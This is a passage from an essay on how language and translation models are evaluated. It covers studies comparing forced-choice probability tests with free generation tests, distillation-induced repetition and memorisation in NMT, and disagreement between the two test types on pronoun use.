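Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for more extreme failures in five language pairs involving German, English, Polish and French. They compared distilled systems with systems of the same size trained on the original data. The distilled systems translated better on average but were 31 percent more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase, such as "in der Regel in der Regel in der Regel" ("as a rule, as a rule, as a rule"), although the figure varied a lot between language pairs.

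The distilled systems also memorised more. Dankers and Raunak counted the training sentences for which a system produced the complete stored translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source. As a share of all translations reproduced word for word, these cases were 57 percent more common in the distilled systems. One distilled system added a website's name that did not appear in the part of the source it was given.

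Both faults are rare in ordinary use, and a contrastive pair would reveal either one only if a tester had thought of it beforehand. Distillation also improved output on training examples with poor translations, where the distilled systems did better than both their teachers and the systems of the same size. Vamvas and Sennrich's main finding still holds, because these results give no evidence that distilled systems drop *un-* or write *Ding*.

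### Do language models show the same gap?

The closest parallel is *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether six open language models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families use the right pronoun for a person. In two of its three datasets, researchers wrote the sentences in advance. One example states Aamari's pronouns and then leaves a blank where a pronoun belongs. The probability test fills the blank with *he*, *she*, *they* and the newer pronoun *xe* in turn and checks which version the model gives the highest probability. The matching generation test cuts the text off before the blank and lets the model continue.

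The researchers converted the third dataset in the opposite direction. The model first generated a continuation of an opening sentence, and they then swapped the pronoun in that continuation and compared the probabilities. This resembles using machine references, except that the tested model produced the text.

The probability test and the generation test disagreed on 20.2 percent of the items. On the two prewritten datasets, the correlation between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.24 across models and pronouns. On the dataset of the models' own text, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues concluded that models are unlikely to write sentences like the prewritten ones, and advised testers to use a test that matches how people will use the model.

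These results agree with those of Vamvas and Sennrich on the benefit of using text that a model would write, but they are harder to interpret. The 20.2 percent includes disagreements in both directions, so it isn't a rate of false alarms. The correlations on the prewritten sets are low partly because the models usually got the pronoun right, which leaves little variation to correlate. On the third dataset, the two tests agree partly because both are built from the same continuation. The program that judged the generated text checked only the first pronoun, which sometimes referred to somebody else.

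Hu and colleagues note that language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet the two English models they tested passed only about 80 percent of the pairs in standard grammar tests. Some of the failures may occur because the two sentences in a pair differ too much in meaning. The committee pair has a similar flaw because it compares a rare noun with a very common one. Other failures may reflect real errors that seldom appear in a model's writing because the model seldom uses the construction being tested.

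An argument from psychology suggests that a forced choice should instead make a system look better than it is. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares choosing between given answers with producing an answer. Children sometimes choose correctly before they can produce the right answer, and a model needs a less precise estimate of the probabilities to rank two options than to generate the right one. The pronoun tests fit this argument, because they made systems look better than they were when those systems wrote *es* whenever they had to produce the German themselves. But the paper also cites a study in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. The answer options can also introduce effects of their own, according to the paper, for example through how common their words are.
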